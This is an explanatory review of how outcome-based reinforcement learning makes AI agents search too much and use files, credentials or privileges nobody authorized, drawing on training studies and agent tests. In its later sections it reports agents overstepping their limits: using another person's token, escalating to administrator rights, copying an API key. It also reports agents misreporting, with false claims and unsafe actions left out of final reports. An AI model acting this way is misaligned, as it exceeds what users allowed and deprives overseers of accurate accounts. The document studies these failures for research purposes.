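# Overeager task completion as a common cause of excess searching and unauthorized access in AI agents

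## Excess searching, excess access and two explanations

An AI agent uses a language model, a program that produces text, to carry out tasks with little human supervision. It may search the web, read files, run commands or send messages. Developers and researchers report that agents often gather more evidence than a task needs and sometimes use files, accounts or permissions that nobody gave them for it. Many of these agents learned to act through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. It is an open question whether that training produces both behaviors through one mechanism or several.

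### Agents, tool calls and runs

The term "agent" has no settled definition. Anthropic (2026), the company that develops the Claude models, acknowledged this in a letter to the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and offered a working definition of agents as AI systems that decide what actions to take and then take them, using outside tools and services to reach a goal on a user's behalf. NIST (2026), in a request for information about agent security, gives a more mechanical description of an agent system as at least one generative AI model and "scaffolding software" that equips it with tools. Engineers more often call this software the harness.

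A language model can only write text, so it uses a tool by writing a tool call, a request in a fixed format that names the tool and its inputs, such as a command that lists the contents of a folder. The harness carries out the call on a computer and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes this cycle for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness sends the model the user's request, instructions and a list of tools, and the model replies with a tool call or a message to the user. After each tool call, the harness queries the model again with the output included. The loop ends when the model replies with a message and no tool call.

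Nothing in that basic loop checks whether the agent already has enough information. A developer can cap the number of steps, and the model's context window (the most text it can process at once) also limits the search, but Bolin notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before a single reply. Unless it reaches one of these limits, the agent stops searching when the model writes an answer instead of another query. The stopping point therefore depends heavily on the model's training and instructions.

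The harness is also the natural place for hard limits on access. It can confine commands to a sandbox, a walled-off part of the computer, and give the model instructions on which folders it may write to and when it must ask the user. The sandbox may not cover every tool. In Codex, according to Bolin, it covers only the command tool that Codex supplies, and tools from outside servers have to enforce their own limits.

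A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a task, with all its steps. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* calls this a trial and distinguishes its transcript, which records every message and tool call, from its outcome, which is the final state of the environment. An agent may say at the end of its transcript that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the airline's database. The same agent can behave differently from one run to the next, so a single transcript is weak evidence of a tendency. The behaviour in a run also depends on both the model and the harness, so the same model may behave differently in another harness.

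### Rewarding the outcome

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, and a grader, usually automatic, scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely and those in low-scoring attempts less likely. Over many tasks, the model's behaviour shifts toward whatever tended to precede a good score.

Outcome-based reinforcement learning rewards a model only for the final result, such as a correct answer or software that passes its tests, and not for the steps that led to it. Anthropic's engineers, writing about testing agents rather than training them, advise against checking for a fixed sequence of tool calls because agents regularly find valid routes that the designers did not foresee. For a question with one correct answer, such as a company's revenue in a given quarter, they suggest checking for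 an exact match. Outcomes are attractive as a training signal because they are similarly convenient to grade.

When the reward depends only on the outcome, two runs that end in the same correct answer earn the same reward, even if one took two steps and the other twenty, or if one stayed among the files the user had in mind and the other did not. In *SAAS*, a method for training search agents, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2026) point out that such a reward carries no signal about when to begin or end a search. Training can even reinforce a wasted step in a successful run, because it credits the whole run.

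This differs somewhat from reward hacking, NIST's term for when training settles on unintended solutions that earn a high reward. A reward-hacking model might deceive the grader by rewriting the tests so that its faulty program passes. Here the model does reach the correct answer, which is what the grader measures, but by a wasteful or intrusive route. The two can overlap, as when an agent enters a forbidden folder to copy the answer key.

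### The sales figure

A hypothetical example shows excess searching and excess access in one run. An analyst at a retail company asks an agent for the company's third-quarter sales. The agent has one tool for searching a shared workspace and another for running commands on the computer. Its first search returns the final quarterly report, which gives the figure as $41 million. The agent searches again and finds the press release, which repeats the number. Three more searches return a slide deck, last year's report and a staff newsletter. The agent then lists the folders outside its workspace, finds one that belongs to the finance department, and opens the ledger inside. The command works because an administrator never blocked the agent's account from that folder. The agent replies that sales were $41 million, and a grader that compares this with the correct number would give it full marks.

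Over-searching means searching when the model already knows the answer, which Tang and colleagues call unnecessary search, or continuing after it has enough evidence, which they call redundant search. The four later searches in the analyst's run are redundant. If the question had been how many months are in a quarter, even one search would have been unnecessary. *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026) also counts searches on questions that have no answer, such as who will be president of the United States in 2075. Excess searching takes time and computing, and it can make the answer worse because each new page may bring in something irrelevant or wrong.

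It is harder to say which of the agent's searches was excessive. A careful human might well check the press release in case the report contained a misprint, and the right amount of checking depends on what the analyst will do with the number. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by looking at many questions together, and define over-searching as continuing to search after the share of correct responses levels off. This is a sensible way to compare systems, but it cannot establish whether the second search in this run was excessive.

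Opening the ledger, however, is access-grabbing, which means using files, accounts, credentials or permissions that the user did not authorize for the task. An agent is also access-grabbing if it finds credentials (passwords or digital keys that prove identity to a computer) in a stray file and logs in with them. *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a related category. It defines an action as overeager if the user's request did not authorize it, explicitly or implicitly, and the action either changes something or reads from a location on a list of sensitive ones. This definition includes deleting unrelated files, which need not involve access-grabbing, but excludes reading an ordinary document without authorization.

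### Ability and authorization

The agent was able to open the finance folder, but that does not show it was allowed to. In conventional software, access is often a reasonable sign of permission, because an administrator lists which accounts may read which files and the system enforces the list. An agent receives much of its authority from a user's instructions, which seldom match its technical permissions. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the relation between user and agent to the one in law between a person and a representative who acts for them within an agreed scope. It notes that an agent's ability to delete files does not give it permission to delete them.

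They record each case as an instruction, a set of criteria for completing the task, and a list of actions outside the authorization, and they judge completion and authorization independently. In the analyst's case, the instruction was to find the sales figure, the correct figure completes the task, and opening the finance ledger is on the list of unauthorized actions. The run is therefore complete but unauthorized, even if the analyst never finds out and no harm follows. If the analyst had been entitled to see the ledger and had asked the agent to check the figure against it, the same command on the same file would have been authorized.

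In practice, users seldom list what is off limits, as Qu and colleagues note, so the agent has to infer the boundary from context. Anthropic's letter describes an agent without email access that passes on a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. It describes another, barred from the personnel system, that works out salaries from budget documents, public information and offer letters in shared storage. The second agent had permission to read every file it used. Anthropic attributes such harms to the same capability that makes agents useful, which is finding paths that the user did not spell out. People are more likely to disagree about the calendar workaround than about an agent that logs in with a colleague's password.

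OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published standard for how its models should behave, requires an agent to stay within a scope that it shares with the user. If the agent cannot complete the task within that scope, it should tell the user and seek approval. The standard also lists expanding permissions among the side effects that an agent should minimize. A task is blocked when it cannot be done in the usual way because a file is missing or the system denies permission. The analyst's task was never blocked, which makes the visit to the finance folder harder to explain.

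### What could connect the two

One explanation is that training gives an agent a completion disposition, a general tendency to finish the task by any available means. Such an agent would keep searching because each search makes a correct answer slightly more likely, and it would use an open folder or a stray password if that helped it finish.

The rival explanation is an acquisition habit. Gathering information so often comes before a reward that the agent learns to gather it whether or not the task requires it. The habit then transfers to new situations, where the agent gathers files and credentials instead of search results.

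Excess searching and unauthorized access may instead have separate causes. On this explanation, an agent learns each behaviour independently because training penalises neither, and both appear in the same agents because the same graders overlooked them.

"Disposition" and "habit" here describe patterns across many runs and don't imply that a model desires anything. The difference between them resembles a distinction in OpenAI's standard, which lets a model consider accumulating data or credentials only as a strict means to following its instructions, never as an end. In the completion account, the agent takes access as a means, though one the user did not authorize, whereas in the acquisition account it takes access whether or not it has a use for it. The sales run fits either account. The ledger might have served as a last check on the $41 million or been one more thing to collect, and the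 transcript of a single run would probably look much the same either way.

A strict harness would keep the agent out of the finance folder under any of these explanations, but the cause still matters because a harness can only be so strict. Under the security rule of least privilege, a system holds only the rights its job requires. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a NIST draft, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to apply this rule to an agent whose necessary actions are not fully predictable in advance. Requiring human approval for every step would close the gap, but Anthropic argues that it would also remove much of the benefit of having an agent. Agents will therefore still have some access they don't need, and what they do with it depends on their training. The user may have to answer for the result, as Zhang and colleagues point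 out about professional work.

If a tendency to finish tasks drives both excess searching and unauthorized access, teaching agents when to stop should reduce both. Agents would have to learn when they have enough evidence and when to tell the user that they are blocked. Only penalizing each search might help less, or even do some harm, because it would leave that tendency in place and make opening the finance folder more attractive by comparison. Excess searches are easy to count, so they might also give early warning of unauthorized access.

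If an acquisition habit transfers from searching to access, the problem could start at an earlier stage of training. Seemingly harmless practice at searching public web pages could lead an agent to take access it wasn't given, even if it never encountered a restricted file in training. A safety team that reviewed only the training tasks involving passwords and permissions would miss the source. If the two behaviours have separate causes, shorter searches would save money but not fix the access problem, and developers would have to train against each behaviour separately.

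## How outcome rewards teach a model to search too much

Researchers understand the origin of excess searching better than that of unauthorized access, and much of it follows from how the reward is calculated. An outcome reward does not penalize searching, and searching tends to raise the chance of a right answer, so in practice the number of searches rises. If searching had no effect on accuracy, the number would merely drift.

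### Scoring a run against its group

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models. The model attempts the same question several times, and a grader gives each run a reward, for example 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The training program then computes an advantage for each run, which measures how well it did compared with the rest of its group:

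advantage = (the run's reward − the group's mean reward) ÷ the standard deviation of the group's rewards

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. A positive advantage makes the choices in that run more likely in future, a negative one makes them less likely, and an advantage of zero doesn't change their likelihood.

Suppose a model makes eight runs at a question it half knows. In four runs it searches once and answers correctly in three. In the other four it answers from memory and is correct in two. The five correct runs each earn a reward of 1 and the three wrong runs earn 0, so the mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is about 0.484. Each correct run has an advantage of (1 − 0.625) ÷ 0.484, or +0.77, and each wrong run has an advantage of −1.29.

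| Runs | Right | Wrong | Mean reward | Mean advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four that search | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | +0.26 |
| Four that answer from memory | 2 | 2 | 0.50 | −0.26 |

Training on this group makes the model more likely to search and less likely to answer from memory, although the reward has no term for searching. The runs that searched scored higher only because they were right more often.

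A penalty for searching would change this. If the grader subtracts a fixed amount for each search, and each searching run searches once, the two halves of the group have the same mean reward when the penalty is 0.25. Above that, the searching runs have the lower mean reward and their average advantage is negative. (Dividing by the standard deviation changes the size of an advantage but not its sign.) The threshold falls to 0.125 per search if each searching run searches twice, and to 0.05 if each searches five times.

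The break-even penalty for searching equals the accuracy that searching adds, which differs from question to question. It might be 0.75 for an obscure fact and zero for something the model knows well. When all eight runs on a question are right, every advantage is zero, so training does not discourage searches that carry no penalty, even useless ones. But the model uses the same weights on every question, so a tendency to search that improves accuracy on hard questions can spread to easy ones.

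*Search-R1* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) trained small models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family to use a search engine, rewarding them only for matching the correct answer exactly. Searching helped the best model average 43% across seven sets of questions, compared with 28% for a model of the same size that had similar training but no search engine. The number of searches rose during training. The researchers told the model it could search as many times as it wanted, which may have encouraged searching, but this instruction stayed the same throughout and so cannot explain the rise.

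Jin and colleagues mostly used Proximal Policy Optimization, an older training method that compares a run's reward with a learned estimate instead of a group average, so the growth in searching is not specific to GRPO's formula. Not all of the growth was excess, since the model was also getting better at using what it found.

### Credit for the whole run

GRPO gives the useless searches in a run the same credit as the useful search that came before them, though outcome rewards can favor the useful one alone. *DeepSeekMath* assigns the same advantage to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a run. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that rewarding only the final output leads to this uniform credit, and notes that it reinforces even irrelevant filler in a successful run. *TACO* (2026) applies the point to tool calls, which training reinforces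 whenever the run ends correctly, whether or not they contributed.

In the eight-run example, one of the successful runs might have made five searches where one was enough. Each of the five would get the same +0.77 as the single search in a run that searched only once. In the sales example, the four redundant searches would get credit for the correct figure, and so would the command that opened the finance ledger.

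This explanation is incomplete because uniform credit also penalizes every step in a failed run, including the sensible ones. A redundant search that has no effect on the answer should appear in right and wrong runs alike, so over many runs the rewards and penalties should roughly cancel. Uniform credit explains why training doesn't remove redundant searches, but not why they become more common.

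Outcome rewards may teach a model to search too much because an extra search occasionally corrects a wrong answer, which is enough to reinforce searching when searches carry no penalty. This would fit a disposition to complete the task. Another possibility is that the model doesn't sharply distinguish between having too little evidence and having enough, so the reinforcement of useful searches carries over to useless ones. That looks more like a habit of acquiring information. Rising search counts are compatible with both explanations.

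Some researchers have tried to fix how training assigns credit. *DRACO* (2026) keeps GRPO's comparison between runs but gives each step its own advantage. *Giving Credit Where It's Due* (2026) takes a similar approach to redundant reasoning, redistributing a run's credit according to what each step contributed.

### The rise in redundant searches

The clearest training record comes from a May 2026 study in which Tang and colleagues trained a search agent with an ordinary outcome reward. The share of runs with no searches fell to nearly zero by step 50. Searches made after the agent already had sufficient evidence kept rising as a share of all searches, eventually approaching half.

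Meanwhile, the proportion of questions the model could answer without searching grew from 12.7% at step 100 to 24.3% at step 300, yet by then it was searching on nearly every question. On seven sets of test questions, agents trained this way searched on 100% of the questions they could answer without searching. This was true for all three models in the study, which had 3, 4 and 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model).

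The figure of a half needs more caution, because Tang and colleagues classed only 13% to 16% of the outcome-trained agents' searches on the test questions as redundant. Part of the gap may come from differences between the training and test questions or in how the team counted redundant searches. Even so, the agents nearly always began a search they didn't need.

These are also very small models by current standards, and they used a 2018 copy of Wikipedia to answer short factual questions, with at most five searches per run. The mechanism doesn't depend on model size, but a larger model knows more answers and might judge better when to stop searching.

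### Charging for searches

Penalizing each search, the obvious remedy, lowered accuracy when Tang and colleagues tried a fixed penalty. The number of searches dropped sharply, and training collapsed at around step 250. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to avoid searching whether or not it needed evidence. The collapse is weaker evidence for this than the drop in searches, because Jin and colleagues saw GRPO training collapse after many steps without any search penalty.

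Even a small penalty for searching is hard to control, probably because GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Suppose all eight runs in a group are right and four of them searched once, incurring a penalty of 0.01. The rewards are then 0.99 and 1, with a mean of 0.995 and a standard deviation of 0.005. The searching runs therefore get an advantage of −1 and the others +1, which is about as strong as the signal that separates right answers from wrong ones.

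That might be welcome on a question the model knows. But if all eight runs are wrong, the same penalty still gives +1 to the runs that didn't search. Training would then discourage searching on the questions the model cannot yet answer.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a related problem in *HiPRAG* when they rewarded individual steps. Their method puts each search query to the model as a plain question and counts the search as unnecessary if the model gives the same answer without searching. A second check looks for steps where the model relied on memory and got something wrong, which they call under-searching. A run with a correct answer in the right format earns a bonus proportional to its share of good steps.

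When Wu and colleagues applied only the check for unnecessary searches, a 3-billion-parameter model under-searched in 52.7% of the steps it took from memory, compared with 47.5% for a model with no bonus. Its accuracy was also slightly lower, at 58.8% against 59.3%. Using both checks cut under-searching to 38.1% and raised accuracy to 64.1%. The rate of unnecessary searches was 4.9% with one check or both, so the one-sided reward worsened the model's decisions about when to search without preventing any more unnecessary searches.

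Raising the bonus's weight from 0.4 to 0.6 lowered accuracy to 62.5%. Wu and colleagues say accuracy fell because differences in step quality among correct runs dominated the training.

Tang and colleagues' own solution, SAAS, sets the penalty according to what the model currently knows. For each question, the model makes four runs with search disabled and four with search available. There are three possible results:

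- If at least two of the runs without search are right, the question counts as one that needs no search, and every search costs 0.05.
- If none of the runs without search is right but at least one with search is, the question needs search. The method finds the correct run that used the fewest searches and charges only for searches beyond that number.
- In any other case the method imposes no penalty.

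The penalty applies only to runs with a fully correct answer, so a wrong run cannot improve its reward by searching less. Training begins with the outcome reward alone and adds the penalty once accuracy stops improving, so that the model learns to use search first. Dropping this first stage cut the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 45.8% to 40.9%.

The penalty for unnecessary searches is mild. Suppose a question needs no search, and of the four runs with search available, three answer correctly with zero, one and five searches, and one answers incorrectly. Their rewards are 1, 0.95, 0.75 and 0. SAAS compares these four runs only with each other, which gives advantages of about +0.81, +0.69, +0.19 and −1.68. Training still reinforces the run with five searches, but much less than the one with none.

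Tang and colleagues compared SAAS with GRPO under an outcome reward alone, averaging over the seven sets of test questions:

| Model size (parameters) | Accuracy, outcome reward | Accuracy, SAAS | Searches per question, outcome reward | Searches per question, SAAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 46.5% | 45.8% | 2.26 | 1.13 |
| 4 billion | 53.6% | 52.8% | 2.21 | 1.25 |
| 7 billion | 50.2% | 48.7% | 2.94 | 0.97 |

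Half or more of the searches, or slightly less than half for the 4-billion-parameter model, apparently added only about one percentage point of accuracy on average. The loss varied by dataset. The 7-billion-parameter model lost no accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, when its average number of searches fell from 2.26 to 0.56. On HotpotQA, where an answer requires combining facts from several documents, its accuracy fell from 57.6% to 53.6%, so some of the searches that SAAS removed were useful.

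The rule for classifying questions could be one reason. The eight-run question above would count as needing no search because two of the four runs from memory were right, even though searching raised the success rate from a half to three-quarters. But requiring three or four correct runs from memory lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy to 43.7% and 43.0% respectively. With SAAS, the three models also still searched on between 46% and 61% of the questions they could answer without searching.

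Comparisons between methods are less reliable than comparisons within one study. Wu and colleagues found that HiPRAG averaged 1.75 searches and Search-R1 averaged 2.45. But when Tang and colleagues tested the two methods at the same model size, HiPRAG searched more, averaging 1.89 searches to Search-R1's 1.47. They also found that a larger HiPRAG model searched on every question it could have answered from memory, while Wu and colleagues report that as few as 2.3% of HiPRAG's searches were unnecessary. The first figure is a share of questions and the second is a share of searches, but the disagreement is still large.

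Developers disagree about whether to discourage or encourage tool calls. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to practical problems in this kind of training, describes a search agent whose reward had separate penalties for the number of tool calls and for repeated queries. *LexiHorizon* (2026) instead adds a bonus for tool calls, because it trains agents for questions that require long searches. The bonus grows with each call up to 30 and applies only to runs that earn some reward for their answer. An agent trained this way would search a lot because its reward explicitly included a bonus for doing so, so a high search count alone doesn't show that an outcome reward was the cause.

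### What an extra search costs

In work at Apple published in January 2026, Xie and colleagues tested already trained models instead of training their own. They built OverSearchQA, a set of 1,188 questions, half of which have no answer. Some of the unanswerable questions ask about the future, some rest on a false premise ("How many eggs do tigers lay?"), and others leave out something essential, such as which Georgia the question means. The answerable questions are similar in length and subject. A model gets credit on an unanswerable question for declining to answer.

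The paper's main measure is tokens per correctness, the total cost of a model's responses divided by the number that are correct. The cost of a response is the number of tokens the model writes, plus a quarter of the number it reads, plus 500 for each search. These weights reflect typical commercial prices. If a model writes 400 tokens, reads 4,000 and searches twice, the response costs 400 + 1,000 + 1,000, or 2,400. The measure rises when extra searches add cost without adding correct answers.

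Across nine models, access to search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. For most models, the most expensive responses were attempts to answer unanswerable questions.

The documents that models retrieve may mislead them. Only 13% to 22% of the documents they retrieved for unanswerable questions indicated that there was no answer. When a search returned only documents like these, models declined to answer about 90% of the time or more, but when it returned none, they declined less than 20% of the time. Xie and colleagues suggest that when an answer is unknowable, models mistakenly conclude that they haven't searched enough. An outcome reward could easily teach this mistake. Search-R1, for instance, rewarded models only for matching a known answer, so they could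 never get a reward for declining.

The study also reports that over-searching is worse in reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. When OpenAI's o4-mini went from low to high reasoning effort, its cost per correct response nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, while its accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a percentage point. A deep research system, designed to investigate a question at length, had a cost per correct response of about 38,900, which was 221 times that of GPT-4o-mini, a simpler OpenAI model, without search.

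These numbers are better evidence of long reasoning than of excess searching, because the measure counts every token. In a separate analysis of correct responses, o4-mini made fewer searches per question than GPT-4o-mini (0.41 against 0.83), and a smaller share of its searches were unnecessary.

In that analysis, the study's most direct measurement of excess, Xie and colleagues took each run that ended correctly, removed searches from the end one at a time, and had the model answer with what remained. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question when 0.36 would have been enough, an excess of 70.5%, or about one surplus search for every four questions. These searches are judged surplus in hindsight, and a model that has just found the right answer may have good reason to check it.

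Telling models that they could decline, showing them examples, or having them first assess whether a question was answerable raised the rate of correct refusals by 11.5 percentage points on average and lowered accuracy on answerable questions by less than two points. The results show that over-searching extends well beyond small research models, although the models tested date from 2025 or earlier. Because Xie and colleagues did not vary how the models were trained, the results do not show that outcome rewards caused the over-searching.

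### Measurements on 2026 models

Newer models still make many searches that yield nothing, though often for a different reason. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (Liu, Zhu et al., 2026) tested six models on 830 difficult questions, using a fixed collection of about 100,000 documents. The six included three large Chinese models with public weights, Kimi K2.6, GLM 5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Human annotators had already marked which documents were relevant to each question, so Liu and colleagues could check whether each search found anything new.

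Depending on the model, between 77.5% and 93.6% of searches added no new evidence. Most of these found nothing relevant, so they were failed searches rather than unnecessary ones. An agent that hasn't found the answer has reason to keep looking, and Liu and colleagues describe the prolonged searching in failed runs as rational continuation. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, and in roughly half or more of them the agent never found a document that could settle the question.

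A closer measure of over-searching counts only the searches an agent made after finding its first decisive document. Of these, 58% to 74% added nothing new. This may still overstate the excess, since some questions had several decisive documents and the agent might not have recognized the first. The extra searching was not associated with better results. GLM 5.1 answered 74.1% of the questions correctly with a median of 14 searches, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b answered 38.0% correctly with a median of 33.

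*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that models trained by reinforcement learning with automatically checkable rewards used tools 65% more than other open models. This fits the arithmetic, although the models may differ in other ways too. There is less evidence about the leading closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. They used tools the least, perhaps because their developers penalized needless calls in training or because the models could do more without help.

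Needless searches can also lead a model to give up a correct answer. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 on 90 questions, first without tools and then with unreliable search results. When a model had answered correctly without tools and then saw a misleading result, it abandoned its answer in 33% to 40% of cases. All four models did this, though the samples were small and the margins of error wide.

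Some agents search too little. *DoGBench* (2026) cites an earlier test, SeekBench, in which search agents trained by reinforcement learning answered before they had enough evidence in 76.5% of runs. Wu and colleagues also found that their own models under-searched far more often than they over-searched. An outcome reward can produce both errors, because a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-supported answer. If searching helps on average, the reward makes the model search more often, but it doesn't necessarily teach the model to recognize when it has enough evidence.

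*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) offers some direct evidence of this gap. Its agents could judge a search result useless but still kept querying. One 8-billion-parameter model stopped sooner when it was allowed to answer without evidence, but it did so regardless of what it had found. When a source failed three times and then recovered, the model answered 55% of the questions before it saw a real result. Agents that were told their search budget stopped when it ran out. Telling them a price per search led them to answer almost every question regardless of the evidence, much as the fixed penalty had done in training.

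## How agents come to use access they were not given

Unauthorized access often begins with a blocked task. The agent looks for another way to finish, finds a credential or an unused permission, and uses it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes an example from an internal trial. A user asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but the model was not logged in. Instead of asking the user to log in, it searched an internal system, found a misplaced access token, which works like a password, and used it. Anthropic reports that the model knew the token belonged to someone else.

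An outcome reward would be higher for this run than for one in which the model stopped to ask, because only this run ends with a submitted change. Training could therefore reinforce the behavior. But the best evidence comes from tests of trained agents, which show much more about when agents overreach than about how training made them do it.

### Matched runs with and without errors

In *Agent Meltdowns* (2026), Jha, Triedman and colleagues at Cornell University gave agents simple tasks and introduced an ordinary error, with no attacker or malicious text involved. They call the result an "accidental meltdown", meaning unsafe or harmful behavior that follows a harmless error.

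The agents worked inside a container, an isolated software environment that could intercept their requests and return an error. It held copies of ten researchers' websites so that requests for those pages did not reach the real sites, but the agents could still reach the rest of the internet. Jha and colleagues also ran each task without the error for comparison. They tested eight models in four harnesses and ran a small pilot with Claude Opus 4.8 in a fifth. The table excludes the pilot.

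| What the user asked for | What went wrong | Runs | Runs with unsafe behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| A summary of a local file | The file did not exist | 180 | 80.6% |
| Whether a script had run properly | A component the script needed did not exist | 180 | 10.6% |
| The gist of a local file | The system denied permission, though administrator rights were available without a password | 180 | 80.0% |
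| One value from a protected file | Reading the file required administrator rights | 180 | 89.4% |
| An analysis of data on a researcher's website | The site reported that the page did not exist | 840 | 69.5% |
| Two details from a web page | The page loaded without one of them | 180 | 14.4% |
| An analysis of an online file | The site refused, citing too many requests | 180 | 91.7% |

Including the pilot, 1,297 of 2,000 runs with errors (64.9%) contained at least one unsafe behavior of medium or high severity, and the affected runs averaged two each. In 406 successful runs without errors, the same method found three unsafe behaviors, two of them low severity. The rate was 66.8 harmful steps per 1,000 in the runs with errors, compared with 0.41 per 1,000 in the runs without.

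The contrast is strong evidence that the errors triggered the behavior, since the agents and requests were otherwise the same. The 64.9% rate is less informative because it depends on the mix of scenarios, and the missing-web-page scenario accounts for 840 of the 1,920 runs outside the pilot. Rewording the requests made little difference, and the rate varied between wordings by 17 percentage points in the protected-file scenario and by less than 9 in the others.

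Two of the errors rarely led to anything unsafe, probably because the agent could still give a reasonable answer. The user had asked whether the script ran properly, so reporting the error completed the task. When part of the web page was missing, the agent could still supply half of what the user wanted. In the remaining scenarios, the error left the agent with nothing to deliver. If this explanation is right, agents act unsafely because the task is blocked, not simply because they get an error.

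"Unsafe behavior" in this study covers much more than unauthorized access. The 13 categories also include false reports to the user, emails to strangers, and extensive searching of public websites. In the runs with GPT-5, an OpenAI model, Jha and colleagues counted 1,108 behaviors of medium or high severity. About a fifth of these (219) involved reading local files outside the task, using or seeking elevated privileges, changing permissions, or opening protected files. The count also includes behaviors that agents only planned, or tried and failed to carry out. But depending on the harness, GPT-5 agents attempted 74% to 98% of what they planned and succeeded in 58% to 85% of those attempts.

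In one run, a user asked an agent for a single value from a protected file, but the system blocked the agent from opening it. The agent searched the computer and learned from a log that it had administrator rights. Without asking the user, it used those rights to copy a large set of stored settings, which contained the value and also the researchers' key for OpenAI's service. It then reported the value without having opened the file.

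Another run went badly wrong without any unauthorized access, because the agent read too much public material. While the researchers were still setting up the study, the agent failed to find a text file on a researcher's website and went on to read every text file in that person's public code repositories. One of them was a well-known safety test that includes requests for help with biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the incident eventually reached the university administration and campus security.

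Users would often not find out what the agents had done. Across all models and harnesses, agents left about half of their medium- and high-severity behaviors out of the final report, including 41% of those that succeeded.

### Longer runs

Errors made runs two to three times as long as the average error-free run of the same task in the same harness, and runs with unsafe behavior were longer still. Jha and colleagues conclude that unsafe behavior is associated with exploration. This is the closest thing in the study to a link between excess searching and excess access.

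The link between longer runs and unauthorized access is weaker than it looks. Longer runs have more steps at which something can go wrong, which explains part of the association but not all of it, since the rate of harmful steps rose about 160-fold while the number of steps only doubled or tripled. A bigger problem is that several of the study's 13 categories of unsafe behavior are themselves forms of exploration. An agent that tries dozens of web addresses in search of a missing page has a run that is both long and, by the study's definitions, unsafe. Showing that exploration leads to unauthorized access would require comparing run lengths for the access categories alone.

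Codex did not fit the pattern on web tasks. Its unsafe runs averaged 94% fewer steps than error-free ones when the page was missing and 61% fewer when the site refused requests. With GPT-5, its usual fault when the page was missing was a false or unsupported claim, which appeared in 80 of 120 runs. These agents apparently gave up early and made claims they had not verified, such as that the data did not exist. An agent trying to finish a task can misreport its results as well as use access it was not given.

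A limit on steps would not solve the problem, because most of the unsafe behavior happened early. Jha and colleagues calculated that stopping every run after 10 steps would have prevented 20% of the meltdowns and cut short 10.6% of the successful error-free runs. Stopping after three would have prevented 69.8% of the meltdowns but also cut short half the successful runs.

### One model in four harnesses

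With the same model, the kind of unsafe behavior depended heavily on the harness. Each of the four harnesses had 228 GPT-5 runs with an error. The table shows the number of medium- or high-severity behaviors in five of the categories.

| Behavior | Claw Code | Codex | HAL | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probing websites for missing or hidden material | 0 | 22 | 94 | 60 |
| Contacting outsiders, or preparing to | 10 | 55 | 111 | 16 |
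| Making false or unsupported claims | 5 | 94 | 8 | 3 |
| Reading local files outside the task | 33 | 21 | 24 | 15 |
| Using or seeking elevated privileges | 11 | 17 | 8 | 30 |

HAL, a general-purpose research harness, accounted for 53% of the web probing, which Jha and colleagues call web reconnaissance, but had the smallest share of privilege escalation. Magentic-One, a system in which several agents share the work, had the largest share of privilege escalation, at 45%. Privilege escalation occurred only in the two scenarios where the system protected a local file, so Magentic-One's 30 cases came from 36 runs. Any theory that attributes both behaviors to a single underlying disposition has to explain why HAL ranked highest on one and lowest on the other.

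However, the harnesses had different tools. Jha and colleagues gave Codex and Claw Code full access to files and the command line, arguing that many people use them this way, and otherwise left the harnesses on their default settings. Magentic-One has a separate web-browsing component. The harnesses also give the model different instructions. The split could reflect which actions each harness made easy, and the study cannot show whether tools, instructions or permissions mattered most.

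Jha and colleagues drafted the categories with the help of two OpenAI models, revised them over several rounds of expert review, and then had the smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, label every run. On 260 behaviors, its labels matched the experts' 96.5% of the time and its severity ratings matched 89.2% of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro reviewed 150 runs that GPT-5.4 mini had labelled as containing a meltdown, and agreed on only 82% of them. If that rate held for every run, the 64.9% would fall to about 53%. Neither model's labelling was blind, because the transcripts show whether an error occurred. Even so, labelling mistakes of this size could not produce a 160-fold difference.

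Some of the severity rules also raise the rate. The guidance forbids a "low" rating for privilege escalation, so even checking whether administrator rights are available counts toward the total.

*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared harnesses and models on a larger scale, in 10,000 runs across four coding harnesses and five models. It flagged 19.5% of the runs as overeager. The harness accounted for 56% of the variation that the paper's statistical model explained, the language model for 21%, and particular combinations of the two for the rest. GLM-5, for example, overreached in 8% of its runs in Claude Code and 57% in OpenHands, an open-source harness.

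SNARE is built to provoke overreach, so these rates do not estimate how often agents overreach in ordinary use. As results come in, it runs more of the kinds of scenario that have already led to overreach, and it adds pressure such as an urgent deadline or a tempting file. One addition invites the agent to clean up anything else it finds, which arguably widens what the user has authorized. Its rules also flag any run that ends with a file added or deleted, even if the user would have accepted the change.

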